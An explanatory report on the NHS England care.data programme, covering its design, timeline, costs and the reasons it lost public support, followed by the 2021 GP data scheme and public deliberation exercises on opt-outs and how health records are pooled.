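# The care.data failure and AI training data: consulting the public before pooling records, and separate opt-outs for separate uses

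## The care.data programme, 2013 to 2016

care.data was a programme of the National Health Service (NHS) in England to copy information from family doctors' records into a central database, join it to hospital records, and let planners, researchers and some businesses work with the result. It became public in spring 2013. NHS England, which oversees the health service and its budget, commissioned it. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), then the national data centre and since absorbed into NHS England, was to collect and hold the data. After a public outcry NHS England halted the programme in February 2014, weeks before the first data were due to move. A pilot scheme followed, and NHS England closed the whole thing in July 2016.

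The failure has become a common example in arguments about pooling, which means copying records from many organisations into one dataset that people can search, link or use for training. Those arguments now extend well beyond medicine, because companies that build AI models pool personal data too.

### GP records and hospital records

Nearly everyone in England registers with a general practice, a local surgery of family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs). The practice keeps a running record of each patient's symptoms, diagnoses, prescriptions, treatments and referrals to specialists. Part of the record is in standard codes, which a computer can count, and part is free text that the doctor types.

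A GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' notes, meaning it is legally responsible for deciding why and how to use the personal data in them. A data controller can normally refuse a request for its data. NHS England (2015) stressed that, for a separate and smaller data request, each GP would have had to authorise the extraction as data controller.

Since the 1980s the NHS has gathered information on every hospital admission in the country, and by 2013 HSCIC held it in a dataset called Hospital Episode Statistics. The dataset left out prescribing and test results, and it did not follow patients after they went home. NHS England's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2014) illustrates the problem with 20 patients who have the same operation. The hospital never hears from them again after discharge and counts the procedure a success. But 10 of them have gone to their GP with complications,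 which only someone who can see both sets of records would notice.

Spotting those 10 patients is a secondary use of their data. Direct use (in health, "direct care") means using a person's data to provide the service that person asked for, as when a GP checks a patient's allergies before prescribing an antibiotic. Secondary use is any other use, and it was the purpose of care.data. NHS England's *Fair Processing Strategy* (2014) classed health services management, preventative medicine and medical research as secondary uses, and gave financial audit as one example.

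Identifiable data, such as a diagnosis listed with an NHS number and date of birth, point to a particular person. De-identified (or pseudonymised) data have the names and numbers removed or replaced with a code. In the 2015 request, NHS England wanted only the first three characters of the postcode and the year of birth. It conceded in its privacy assessment that de-identified data could still be traced to a person. Someone who knows that a patient with a rare disease lives in a certain area, for example, might be able to pick out the record.

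### The planned route of the data

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 let NHS England direct HSCIC to collect data from every provider of NHS-funded care, so long as NHS England needed the data for its own functions. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to pass on confidential information, under a common law duty of confidence, but the Act set that requirement aside. The Data Protection Act 1998 still applied, and under its "fair processing" rule patients still had to be told what would happen to their data. NHS England used its power in December 2013, according to the official plan for the later pilots, *care.data Project Initiation Document for Pathfinders* (Sharples, 2015).

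The standard NHS contract obliged GP practices to transfer patients' data unless the patient had opted out (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015, *The social licence for research*). GPs therefore kept their duty as data controllers to inform patients, but lost most of their say over where the records went. Care.data had two opt-outs, which stopped the data at different points.

HSCIC was to extract data from practices' computer systems every month, using its General Practice Extraction Service (GPES). The extracts would include codes for diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, treatments and referrals, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender. They would exclude names, street addresses, free text and a list of especially sensitive items. The first extract was to cover only what doctors had recorded since autumn 2013, though NHS England hoped to include older records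 eventually. Under the January 2014 plan, HSCIC would start with 1% of practices, expand to 10%, and then include all of them. GPES was years behind schedule. The National Audit Office's *General Practice Extraction Service investigation* found that the original business case promised a service in 2009-10, but the first customer received data in April 2014.

At HSCIC, software would use the four identifiers to match each GP entry to the same person's hospital record. NHS England considered using fewer identifiers but decided that this would produce more false matches and leave more records unmatched, and that the unmatched patients might differ systematically from the rest. Until the matching was done, HSCIC would store the identifiers apart from the clinical data and, where practicable, let each member of staff see only one or the other. It would then remove the identifiers.

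An alternative was pseudonymisation at source, in which every practice and hospital would use a shared key to turn each patient's identity into a code before sending any data. The codes would still match across settings, so HSCIC could join a patient's records without needing to know whose they were. HSCIC judged this impractical because too many kinds of provider used too many different computer systems.

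The last step was release, which NHS England sorted by colour:

- Green data were totals and averages. HSCIC would publish them after hiding very small counts.
- Amber data were de-identified records of individual patients. They would go only to approved users, under contracts that fixed the purpose and banned any attempt to work out who the patients were.
- Red data were identifiable. HSCIC could release them only on a legal basis, such as the patient's consent, an emergency like a disease outbreak, or "section 251 approval", a statutory permission to use confidential patient information without consent.

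The limits were initially meant to be tighter than the law required. Amber data would go only to commissioners, the NHS bodies that plan and buy care, and red data would leave HSCIC only for an overriding public interest. HSCIC's Data Access Advisory Group would review applications, and the external Confidentiality Advisory Group would also review those from researchers who wanted sensitive, identifiable data.

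The programme always planned to expand both its users and its data. Sharples listed researchers, clinicians, medical charities and businesses that support the NHS among those it would serve, and in September 2014 the programme applied for approval to use GP data for purposes other than commissioning. A slide deck by NHS England (2013) shows clinical audits, disease registries, community health services and social care on a timeline that ran to 2015/16.

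### The six aims

NHS England gave the programme six official aims. In the wording of the 2014 privacy assessment, with its own illustrations, they were:

1. Greater accountability: citizens could compare, for example, prescribing patterns and waiting times across England.
2. Informed choices: patients could look up success rates and side effects before choosing a treatment.
3. Greater efficiency: a practice could see that its neighbours prescribed more economically.
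4. Better outcomes: analysts could follow patients from diagnosis to discharge and beyond, and see which treatment worked best.
5. Improved customer services: patients would eventually get access to their own data and could share it with a charity or a relative.
6. Economic growth: researchers, app developers and small analytics firms would have data to build on, and the UK would strengthen its position in the life sciences.

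An earlier version, which Carter and colleagues reproduce, lists "transparency" instead of efficiency. It also states the sixth aim more bluntly, as making England "the default location for world-class health services research".

### Chronology

In April 2013, soon after NHS England took up its full role, the Health Secretary promised that the NHS would honour patients' objections to their data leaving the practice, except in circumstances such as a public health emergency. The programme became public that spring. The formal direction to HSCIC followed in December.

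In January 2014, NHS England began sending a leaflet, *Better Information Means Better Care*, to every household in England. Delivery took four weeks, and a telephone helpline ran alongside it. Hoeksma (2014), in *The NHS's scheme*, expected many people to find the leaflet among the pizza flyers. Critics objected that it explained the benefits but not the risks and came without an opt-out form.

On 18 February 2014 NHS England announced that it would delay care.data until the autumn. Digital Health's *Care.data delayed* (2014) reported that the first extractions had been due in March and would have covered the country by May. NHS England's statement (2014) gave the original start as April. A "listening period" followed, with more than 150 events and meetings around the country.

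As of September 2014, the Major Projects Authority, the Cabinet Office unit that checked large government projects, rated the programme Red, the lowest of its five ratings. The reasons, according to Department of Health (2015) data on major projects, were that the programme still had to settle its scope and finances, appoint a full-time senior owner, and agree explicit criteria for going ahead or stopping.

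In October 2014, NHS England named Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen as the pilot areas, which it called pathfinders. Together they had at most 265 practices and 2 million patients. The ministerial answer in *Medical Records* (2014), on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary questions, dates the announcement to 7 October, while Sharples gives 6 October. The Health Secretary had made it a condition that no data would leave any practice, even in the pilots, until Dame Fiona Caldicott told him she was satisfied with the safeguards. Caldicott was the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of patient information.

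In January 2015, MPs on the parliamentary health committee heard that the regulations restricting access to the data had still not been published. In February, a minister told Parliament that pilot data would be viewable only inside a secure facility at HSCIC in Leeds (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2015). The final pilot plan followed in March and allowed access only to approved analysts from four public bodies.

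In June 2015, Blackburn with Darwen was preparing to be the first area to restart the scheme. ITPro's *Care.data scheme due to restart despite ongoing privacy concerns* reported that patients there would get the chance to opt out by the end of the month.

The programme paused again in September 2015. That month the Health Secretary commissioned two reviews, as he later set out in the Department of Health's *Review of health and care data security and consent*. The Care Quality Commission, the health and care inspectorate, was to examine data security in the NHS. Caldicott was to write new security standards and propose a new model of consent and opt-outs.

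By the end of October 2015, 124 practices had signed up for the pilot, fewer than half the possible number, according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2015). Somerset had 56 of them, and Leeds, the only city taking part, had 15.

Caldicott's report, the National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs*, came out on 6 July 2016. HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, reported that Caldicott asked the government only to "consider" the future of care.data. NHS England closed the programme the same day. George Freeman, the life sciences minister, announced the decision and said the government remained committed to sharing information.

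### Records collected and money spent

The care.data pilots never took data from practices, though accounts of the programme differ on this. On 21 July 2016, two weeks after the closure, the Department of Health told Parliament that nobody had extracted any data from GP practices under care.data (the full answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, 2016). The February 2015 answer was the same for the period up to then, and The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared* also reports that the upload never happened. Some of the confusion may come from GPES, which started delivering data in April 2014, but to other customers, and some from the restart that Blackburn with Darwen announced but never reached.

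There is no official total for the programme's cost. In the same July 2016 answer, the department said that neither NHS England nor HSCIC could yet give a final figure. Its major projects data cover only 2014/15 and leave the whole-life cost blank. They list £4.08 million from NHS England and £1.2 million from HSCIC, all for the pilot stage. Before the second pause, Sharples estimated that the pilots would cost a further £4.11 million in 2015/16.

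NHS England spent £7.7 million on care.data between April 2013 and June 2016, according to figures obtained through a freedom of information request and reported in The Register's *Scrapped NHS care.data ballsup cost taxpayer almost £8m* (2016). The total cost was higher, because this figure excludes spending by HSCIC. The £7.7 million is far below the planned spending of over £50 million reported in Digital Health's *Care.data cost more than £50m* (2014). Of the £1.328 million spent in 2013/14, £926,778 went to the company that handled the leaflets, according to Computing's *NHS reveals it has only spent £1.3m on care.data to date*.

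Accounts of care.data sometimes include figures for GPES, which had a separate budget. The expected cost of GPES rose from £14 million to £40 million during planning and procurement, according to the National Audit Office's *General Practice Extraction Service* (2015). HSCIC took over the system in April 2013 and found that it did not work, and the project incurred at least £5.5 million in write-offs and delay costs. The NHS had begun planning GPES years before care.data and meant it for many users, so counting the £40 million as part of care.data would overstate the programme's cost.

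## Why care.data lost public support

Most people in England could first have heard of care.data in January 2014, when a leaflet arrived by post. By then Parliament had passed the law behind the programme, NHS England had directed HSCIC to collect the data, and the first extraction was two or three months away. Patients could still object individually, but the design was no longer open to discussion.

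### Decisions before the leaflet

Some engagement took place before that point, but very little of it was with patients. *A case example of public trust in online records* (Childs and McLeod, 2015) gives a month-by-month timeline drawn from official pages, news reports and campaign material. It begins in December 2011, when the government announced a consultation on changing the NHS Constitution, which sets out patients' rights and responsibilities. The change would let researchers use patients' data unless the patient opted out. The amended text of 2012, as Carter and colleagues describe it, included an expectation that patients would share their information for planning and research. Patients could ask not to, but the NHS could refuse if it thought the public interest outweighed their request. The consultation dealt with a general principle and took place a year before care.data became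 public.

The programme first appeared in December 2012, in NHS England's planning guidance. NHS England had not told the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, or the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, about it, so their joint IT committee had to ask for a meeting. After that, both bodies helped to plan the programme and write its guidance for GPs and its material for patients. Childs and McLeod credit the two bodies' advice for the opt-out that the Health Secretary announced in April 2013, and wonder why the original plan lacked something so basic.

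Patients' organisations had a much smaller role. NHS England said it had consulted many organisations and sent information to thousands of patient groups, charities and voluntary bodies. Childs and McLeod suspect it confused sending information with consulting. They found no consultation with the wider public, or with the charities that know what people with particular conditions need. Meanwhile, privacy campaigners founded medConfidential in January 2013 specifically to oppose the plan, and in February the national press carried warnings about confidentiality from the BMA and the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

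An independent advisory group approved the extraction in April 2013, and HSCIC meant to start in September, according to Presser, Hruskova and colleagues in *Care.data and access to UK health records*. At that stage NHS England had no stated plan to consult or inform the public. But by June it had a general leaflet ready, *How information about you helps us to provide better care* (2013), which described linking information from the different places where people receive care so that analysts could compare areas. In August GPs received a letter giving them eight weeks to tell their patients about the scheme.

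Practices were legally responsible for informing patients, but could not hold the data back if they ran out of time. Many said they had neither the time nor the money to inform patients, and some considered a boycott. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, also criticised the rollout. In October NHS England took over informing patients. Digital Health's *£1m national leaflet drop on care.data* (2013) reported a cost of £1 million for leaflets and about £800,000 for a helpline, with the leaflets due in January and the first extractions in the spring.

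### The household leaflet

The leaflet *Better Information Means Better Care* explained what the NHS could learn from linked records but left out the risks. It mentioned care.data only when directing readers to an NHS website for more information. It also had no opt-out form, so anyone who objected had to speak to their GP. Digital Health's *Care.data campaign leaflet slammed* (2014) quoted a critic who called the lack of a form "ridiculous". Carter and colleagues add that the leaflet did not make clear who would get the data, for which purposes or on what terms.

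NHS England and HSCIC had written about the risks elsewhere. HSCIC had acknowledged in 2012 that someone might re-identify a few patients. When the leaflets went out, NHS England's chief data officer, Geraint Lewis, went further in *Better Information Means Better Care* (2014), an NHS England web announcement with the same title as the leaflet. He conceded that a determined analyst could in theory re-identify people in the amber data (the de-identified individual records) by linking it to other datasets, and described the contracts and penalties meant to prevent this. He also argued that it would be wrong to exclude private companies "simply on ideological grounds". The public could therefore read a fairly frank account, but only people who already knew about care.data would have looked for it.

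In late 2013 the Independent Information Governance Oversight Panel, an advisory body, also warned NHS England that the leaflet was not fit for purpose. The printers already had the text, and NHS England went ahead. The public learned of the advice only when the panel's annual report came out in January 2015.

Royal Mail's contract required it to deliver leaflets to 99% of households, or 26.5 million homes. The leaflets were not addressed to people by name, and Presser and colleagues report that some arrived inside junk-food menus. There was no national television campaign or press conference, though NHS England posted an animated video on YouTube.

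In February 2014 ICM Research polled 860 adults for BBC Radio 4's *PM* programme. Only 29% recalled getting a leaflet, and about 45% were unaware of the plan to share GP data, according to the BBC's *Adults 'unaware of NHS data plans'*. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the low figure. But the poll measured whether people remembered the leaflet, not whether it was delivered. Royal Mail delivered to households while ICM asked individuals, and one adult may have thrown the leaflet away before others in the home saw it.

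Lewis told the BBC that he was looking into missing leaflets with Royal Mail, and that he was pleased more than half of those polled knew about the changes. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because if about 55% knew of the plan and at most 29% remembered the leaflet, at least a quarter of the sample had heard of care.data some other way. Many of them probably heard from the press, which was by then covering the row.

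Two other surveys also suggested that the public was poorly informed. *GPs worry patients lack information* (Management in Practice, 2014) reports a survey for the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors in legal disputes, in which 67% of patients said they had not received the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. In ComRes' *Royal College of General Practitioners Care.data Survey* (2014), most of the 1,782 adults surveyed in England thought the case for the database had not been well publicised.

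### The social licence argument

Carter and colleagues doubt that care.data would have kept public support even if everyone had read the leaflet. They base this on the idea of a social licence, meaning public acceptance of an activity, which legal permission alone does not secure. The idea comes partly from the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote about the licence that society grants to certain professions, and partly from studies of industries such as Australian mining. A mining company can obey every law and still face protests, delays and tighter rules if the public does not approve of what it does.

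Carter and colleagues think the planners of care.data took public support for granted. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, which speaks for medical researchers, had claimed strong public support for research on medical records and blamed over-cautious regulators for holding that research back. But most of the evidence for this support came from people who had agreed to a particular study, often about their own illness. It was unclear whether the public would also support copying nearly everyone's GP record each month for research questions that nobody could list in advance.

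From there the argument has three premises.

First, care.data gave people weak grounds for trust. Earlier studies had found that research participants seldom weigh the details on a consent form. They look for signs that the process is legitimate and that someone is protecting them, and the form itself is one of those signs. Patients could therefore have accepted care.data while knowing little about it, if the signs had been good. Instead, they got a leaflet that looked like junk mail, and their GP might have had neither the time nor the information to discuss the programme. Carter and colleagues treat the leaflet's missing details as evidence that the planners had misunderstood what trust required, not as a direct cause of the failure.

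The second premise is that the scheme broke with what patients expect of GPs. Patients confide in a family doctor on the understanding that only the people caring for them will know what they say. The law has never made that confidentiality absolute, and patients do not legally own their records. But a routine monthly transfer of data was a large change to the customary understanding, and some patients might respond by confiding less. Paul Cundy, a long-standing chair of the BMA's IT committee, told Presser and colleagues that GPs see the record as a reflection of their relationship with the patient, since it holds personal details that go well beyond test results.

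The third premise is doubt about whether care.data was a public good. Five of its six aims concerned the quality and running of care. The sixth tied research to economic growth, an unfamiliar justification for people used to a public service. The NHS in England was also no longer a single organisation, so a transfer "within the NHS" could mean a transfer to a private contractor. Carter and colleagues think a social licence can accommodate the aim of creating wealth, so long as people are confident that someone can hold the users of the data to account.

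The article concludes that care.data had legal authority but lacked legitimacy. This seems largely right as an account of why people were upset, but the article relies on research about other studies and includes no interviews or survey of people who objected to care.data. Its argument also risks being circular, because one can say of any scheme that met with protest that it had no social licence. It partly avoids this by naming conditions that one can check separately: two-way communication, no exploitation, and service of the public good.

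In Scotland, people working on the Scottish Health Informatics Programme drew on public engagement exercises to develop rules for linking records within existing law. For each proposed linkage, they could choose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation according to the risk. This supports the argument for consulting the public before pooling records, but the Scottish programme also differed from England's in design, so it is hard to say how much the engagement contributed.

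### Communication, GPs and governance

Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, told MPs in 2015 that one of the main reasons care.data failed was that its leaders had done too little work with GPs and the public on its purpose. According to Digital Health, she said the programme would need to communicate much better with both groups if it restarted. NHS England had reached a similar conclusion and designed the pilots partly to test addressed letters, emails and texts.

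Poor communication damaged support for care.data, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the best-informed people were among the most hostile. In a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, which Presser and colleagues cite, 41% said they would opt out of the scheme themselves and another 16% were undecided. Some of this reluctance may reflect anger over workload and legal risk. But in July 2014 the BMA's representatives voted to halt care.data, and their reasons included the threat to confidentiality, the commercial use of data and the opt-out model, none of which a better leaflet would have changed.

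Caldicott's point about GPs also needs refining, because the BMA and the RCGP had been involved since the end of 2012 and were publicly backing the awareness campaign in October 2013. Four months later the BMA was calling for a stronger campaign and an urgent meeting with NHS England. Its members disagreed, with hospital specialists generally more favourable to a central database than GPs. NHS England seems to have assumed that the co-operation of two national bodies meant the consent of the thousands of practices that would have to face the patients.

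Childs and McLeod put more weight on weak governance, and the list is long:

- NHS England published its privacy assessment in mid-January 2014, with the leaflet drop already under way.
- That same week it emerged that the strategic business case was unfinished and had not gone to the Treasury.
- Nobody had written the code of practice that the law required by the time the programme first stopped.
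- At the first parliamentary hearing, officials from NHS England and HSCIC could not answer many questions about procedure.
- An independent advisory group with seats for patient and privacy organisations came into being in March 2014, a month after the halt.

In December 2014 the oversight panel still had 27 questions for the national programme and seven conditions for each pilot area. Few patients would have followed any of this, but it explains why NHS England could say so little when critics asked who would get the data and under what rules.

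### Hospital data and the insurers

On 24 February 2014 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the NHS Information Centre, HSCIC's predecessor, had released hospital admissions data covering 1989 to 2010 to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries. Actuaries calculate risk, largely for insurers and pension funds. According to Childs and McLeod, the centre had linked the records to a commercial dataset on people's social and economic circumstances and handed over the de-identified result in January 2012 for an administrative fee of £2,220. The institute, a not-for-profit body, wanted to study how rates of critical illness vary, and its report helped actuaries price insurance against it.

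NHS England had announced the delay the week before this February story, although accounts of care.data often say the story sank the programme. Worries about commercial access were also older than the story. In May 2013 the press had reported that Bupa, a private healthcare company, had approval to use sensitive hospital data. The February story did make the programme much harder to restart. In his January announcement Lewis had mocked the idea that the NHS would sell records to the highest bidder, and now the papers were reporting something that looked quite like it.

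In March an MP complained that the management consultancy PA Consulting had loaded NHS hospital data onto Google's servers. The Information Centre had supplied the data, knew about the plan, and had written assurances that Google staff could not see them. HSCIC then published a register of its releases for April to December 2013, which listed 347 releases of de-identified data and 75 of identifiable data to 160 organisations, 56 of them private. In June a review by Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director of HSCIC, counted 3,059 releases between 2005 and 2013 and found lapses in the controls. One research programme was still receiving identifiable records without legal authority. Three reinsurance companies, which insure other insurers, had agreements running into 2015 or 2016.

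None of these data came from care.data, which never collected any. But HSCIC was also going to hold the GP records and decide on applications for them, so people could reasonably judge its promises by what it and its predecessor had done with hospital records. The government in effect accepted the criticism when it proposed new restrictions in March, and the Care Act 2014 then limited sharing to purposes that benefit health or care. Childs and McLeod read this as a sign that the original law had not given the protection critics were asking for.

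### People who opted out

*Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, by Vezyridis and Timmons, gives the most direct evidence of why people objected to care.data. In 2016 they interviewed 27 people: 11 researchers who worked with databases of GP records, 7 GPs, and 9 citizens who had opted out of care.data or campaigned against it. Most participants were older and well educated, and they recruited the citizens through social media and a patient group's newsletters. The citizens were engaged objectors, and a sample of nine is too small to show how common their reasons were among the roughly 1.5 million opt-outs the paper mentions.

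None of the participants rejected the scientific value of the data in principle, and one citizen said they might opt back in once the programme's leaders had got it right. Participants objected to having no say. A GP compared it to a charity that takes your donation and then tells you that you have no say in how it spends the money. Citizens disliked the all-or-nothing choice because they might have agreed to university research but refused a company that would keep the results to itself. They also wanted a share of the benefits to come back to the NHS.

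The releases of hospital data mattered a great deal to critics. One citizen said the "fire storm around care.data was only partially about care.data", because people had just discovered what the NHS had been doing with hospital data for 25 years. Others feared that the scheme would help bring private insurance into the NHS, with companies using the data to learn how the service works and pick out healthy customers. One researcher did not object to using records but worried that drug companies would mine GP data to market expensive antidepressants.

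There was less agreement on a remedy. Several citizens admired Caldicott, but most did not trust HSCIC or the Information Commissioner to decide for them, and one trusted a supermarket more than the NHS with personal data. They accepted that not everyone would want to manage their own choices, and some suggested GPs could do it for those people. The researchers liked strict controls in principle, and one thought officials privately feared an opt-in because so many people would decline. Their own work had also suffered, because some organisations had withdrawn from an existing research database after care.data.

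### Whether earlier engagement would have been enough

The same design could plausibly have survived if public discussion had started earlier. The objectors in the interviews supported the principle, the two main doctors' bodies were willing to help, and the hospital database had run for decades without much protest. A year of open discussion might have let NHS England explain the benefits before newspapers began warning of the dangers.

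People objected to the design's single all-or-nothing choice, its list of possible users, and its transfer of identifiers out of the practice. Presser and colleagues report that, under the initial design, patients who missed the chance to opt out before launch could not withdraw afterwards, and neither could children whose parents had left their records in. Discussing these features would have been awkward for NHS England unless it was prepared to change them.

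The government changed care.data when critics got a hearing. It added an opt-out after the doctors' bodies became involved. After the outcry, it restricted the permitted purposes by law, then confined the pilot data to a secure facility and to analysts from four public bodies. Earlier engagement would therefore probably have produced something closer to the 2015 version before the scheme got a bad reputation. Whether patients would have accepted that version is unknown, because it never ran.

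### The 2021 scheme

In 2021 the government tried again with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) launched on 12 May. According to a briefing for MPs (BMA and RCGP, 2021), patients had until 23 June to opt out, and the new system would start on 1 July. That gave the public six weeks, two fewer than GPs had been given in 2013 to inform their patients.

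The scheme's design improved on care.data. It would save practices work by replacing some 300 separate collections with one. Software at the practice would replace identifiers with codes before any data left, close to the method HSCIC had once thought impractical. NHS Digital could still reverse the codes where it had a valid legal reason. But the opt-out had a familiar flaw. Anyone who opted out after the collection began could stop only further collection and sharing, as *Is enough being done to inform patients about plans to use data* explained in the *British Journal of General Practice*.

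On 4 June the RCGP asked the Health Secretary for an immediate delay, because proper communication with the public had not yet begun and the deadline was 19 days away (RCGP, *College writes to Health Secretary calling for immediate delay*, 2021). Within a week the government had postponed the start to 1 September. Westmore and Calland, writing for the Health Research Authority and the Confidentiality Advisory Group in *An open letter* (2021), strongly supported the collection but welcomed the delay. WiredGov reported that the Information Commissioner saw "considerable confusion" about the scheme among health workers and the public. More than a million people opted out, according to ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out*.

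The BMA and RCGP followed up in July with a list of demands. One was that NHS Digital must be able to delete data it had collected before a patient opted out (BMA and RCGP (2021)). On 19 July the minister Jo Churchill dropped the September date and set no new one. Churchill (2021), in *GP Data for Planning and Research*, promised GPs that uploads would start only when four conditions were in place:

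- NHS Digital could delete a patient's data if the patient opted out, even after the upload.
- The backlog of opt-outs had been cleared.
- NHS Digital had built a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse data without taking copies away.
- A campaign of engagement and communication had made patients more aware of the scheme.

Churchill added that the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian would have to be satisfied with the arrangements for the research environment. Only the last of the four conditions is about informing people. The first and third change what the system can do, and they address two complaints from 2014, that patients could not withdraw once they were in the system and that copies of the data went to outside organisations. The conditions were negotiated with doctors' bodies under pressure, so they are better evidence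 of what those bodies would accept than of what patients wanted. Still, they suggest that a longer campaign for the May design would not have been enough.

The 2021 scheme never got far enough to test the new terms. NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme* promised a redesign "from the ground up", with a listening phase before any launch, but the scheme still had no start date in June 2024. HSJ's *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles* lists a report that a 75% budget cut within a single year had put the ministerial commitments out of reach. On 30 October 2025 NHS England withdrew the technical standard that GP software had to follow to send the data (*Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard*, 2025).

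The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) ran a national public engagement programme on health data from 2024 to 2026. A further round with GPs and practice managers was due to run from April to September 2026, according to DHSC's *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers* (2026). Practices are still the data controllers for their patients' records, but Ali's *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026) describes a proposal to move control from clinicians to politicians. A Health Bill would create a single patient record for everyone in England, and PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argues that the record's success depends on writing patients' rights into the bill.

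## Consulting the public before data are pooled

NHS England seems to have confused informing the public about care.data with consulting it. The mistake is common because people now use "consultation" loosely for almost any contact with the public. At least five different activities go by that name, and they give people very different amounts of influence.

| Form | Who takes part | What they can change | When it happens |
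|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Everyone affected, if the message reaches them | Only the use of their own data, and only if there is an opt-out | After the decision |
| Opinion survey | A sample of the public, usually 1,000 people or more | Nothing directly, though a bad result may warn officials off a plan | At any time |
| Consultation | Anyone who responds, which tends to mean organisations and people with strong views | Details of a draft plan, if officials accept the comments | Between the draft and the final decision |
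| Deliberation (citizens' juries, assemblies, summits) | Roughly 20 to 130 people who resemble the wider population | Whatever the organisers put to them, if the decision-maker accepts their advice | Ideally before the design is final, but often later |
| Standing membership | A few members of the public, for a term of years | A lot if the seat carries a vote, less if it is advisory | Throughout, including after launch |

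NHS England used the care.data leaflet to inform the public, without asking for its views. It would have learned more from a survey, but people answer surveys quickly, and most have never thought about this subject. Braunack-Mayer, Adams and colleagues surveyed 2,604 people in Australia for *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* (2024). Over 90% would share their GP records for their own care, against 45% for planning health services and 36% for research. On many questions, about a quarter were undecided. Wording also affected the answers. People were much less willing to share records with planners and researchers than to share them for planning and research.

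A citizens' jury gives people time to learn about an issue before they vote on it. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s. Organisers recruit a small group that resembles the population, and the jurors question expert witnesses, debate among themselves, vote and give their reasons. Citizens' assemblies and summits work in much the same way with about 100 people.

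Members of standing panels have influence for longest, but usually only as advisers. Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, has had a Public Advisory Board since 2019 and welcomed fifteen new members in June 2026 (HDR UK, *Warm welcome to new members of Health Data Research UK's Public Advisory*, 2026). NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel* describes the NHS's own panel, which began in summer 2021 as an advisory group for that year's GP data scheme and was given a wider remit in 2023.

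### Four exercises on health data

In 2016, the year care.data closed, two citizens' juries in Greater Manchester considered a very similar proposal. The organisers asked jurors to suppose that an NHS body wanted to link their GP and hospital records, without names, for research and for checking the quality of care. Jurors were asked whether the body should be allowed to do this and, if so, who should get access.

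For *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) selected juries of 17 from 355 eligible applicants. They matched each jury to the census on gender, age, ethnicity and education, and to a national survey on attitudes to privacy. Each jury sat for three days and heard the same five witnesses. A GP and an official from the data protection regulator gave factual briefings, a researcher argued for wider use of records, Sam Smith of medConfidential argued for more patient control, and a bioethicist gave arguments on both sides. The findings went to the research bodies that had paid for the juries and to a workshop with national policymakers, but no actual scheme depended on them.

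OneLondon, a partnership of the NHS and local government in the capital, wanted one set of rules for London's five integrated care systems, the regional groupings of health and care bodies. In February and March 2020 it held a summit of about 100 people over two weekends. According to OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*, recruiters approached people in the street in all 32 boroughs and set quotas for age, ethnicity, health and attitudes to data sharing. Participants received £400 each for the four days. A separate workshop heard from about 20 people in vulnerable groups, such as refugees, sex workers and former prisoners, who might not have felt safe at a large event.

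This is the clearest case of policy following the public's advice. The five care systems agreed a single framework, according to OneLondon's *How we use your health and care data* (2023). Participants had also asked for a standing citizens' advisory group, and OneLondon's *OLHDS Involvement Update 2526* (2026) shows that one is operating. It probably helped that the bodies that commissioned the summit would also write the rules.

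Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, the government used temporary legal powers to set up several data-sharing schemes without giving the public a say. Between March and May 2021, three online juries of 18 people considered three of these schemes over eight sessions. The schemes were already running by then, so the jurors could only advise on whether they should continue and who should decide.

The jurors' favourite was OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing GP records in place without handing out copies. According to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, 77% very much supported the decision to introduce it, against 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, which gathered data centrally. Majorities wanted both to continue for as long as they were valuable, but only 6% thought the minister or organisation in charge should make that decision. Most preferred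 an independent body of experts and lay people. A government-commissioned review by Goldacre and Morley (2022) cited the juries extensively in support of secure platforms.

The largest effort followed the failure of the 2021 scheme. NHS England and the health department set aside up to £2 million to March 2025, and NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* (2023) names the London summit as the model. The research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy ran four rounds between May 2024 and January 2026:

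1. Access to data for research, and the commercial value of the data.
2. The single patient record, and the use of GP data beyond a patient's own care.
3. Opt-outs.
4. Linking health records to other data, such as those held by other government departments.

In each round, 98 to 115 people completed 15 to 18 hours of meetings as a core group. Researchers also spoke to 70 to 90 people from groups that such exercises usually miss, and surveyed at least 2,000 others who had not deliberated.

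### Opt-outs and commercial users

Deliberation mostly made people more willing to share data. In Manchester, 33 of the 34 jurors ended up supporting secondary use. Tully and colleagues count 17 who became more willing to share for public benefit and 2 who moved towards more patient control. In London, support for uses beyond a patient's own care also grew as people learned more.

Almost all the participants still wanted patients to have a choice. Of the Manchester jurors, 24 wanted an opt-out, 6 wanted an opt-in, and 3 thought it enough for the NHS to publish its plans. The national data opt-out lets patients in England keep their confidential information out of research and planning. The Londoners wanted to keep it and add a way to opt back in. A later jury of 18 people, in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, largely accepted an opt-out system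 even for doctors' typed notes, which care.data had excluded.

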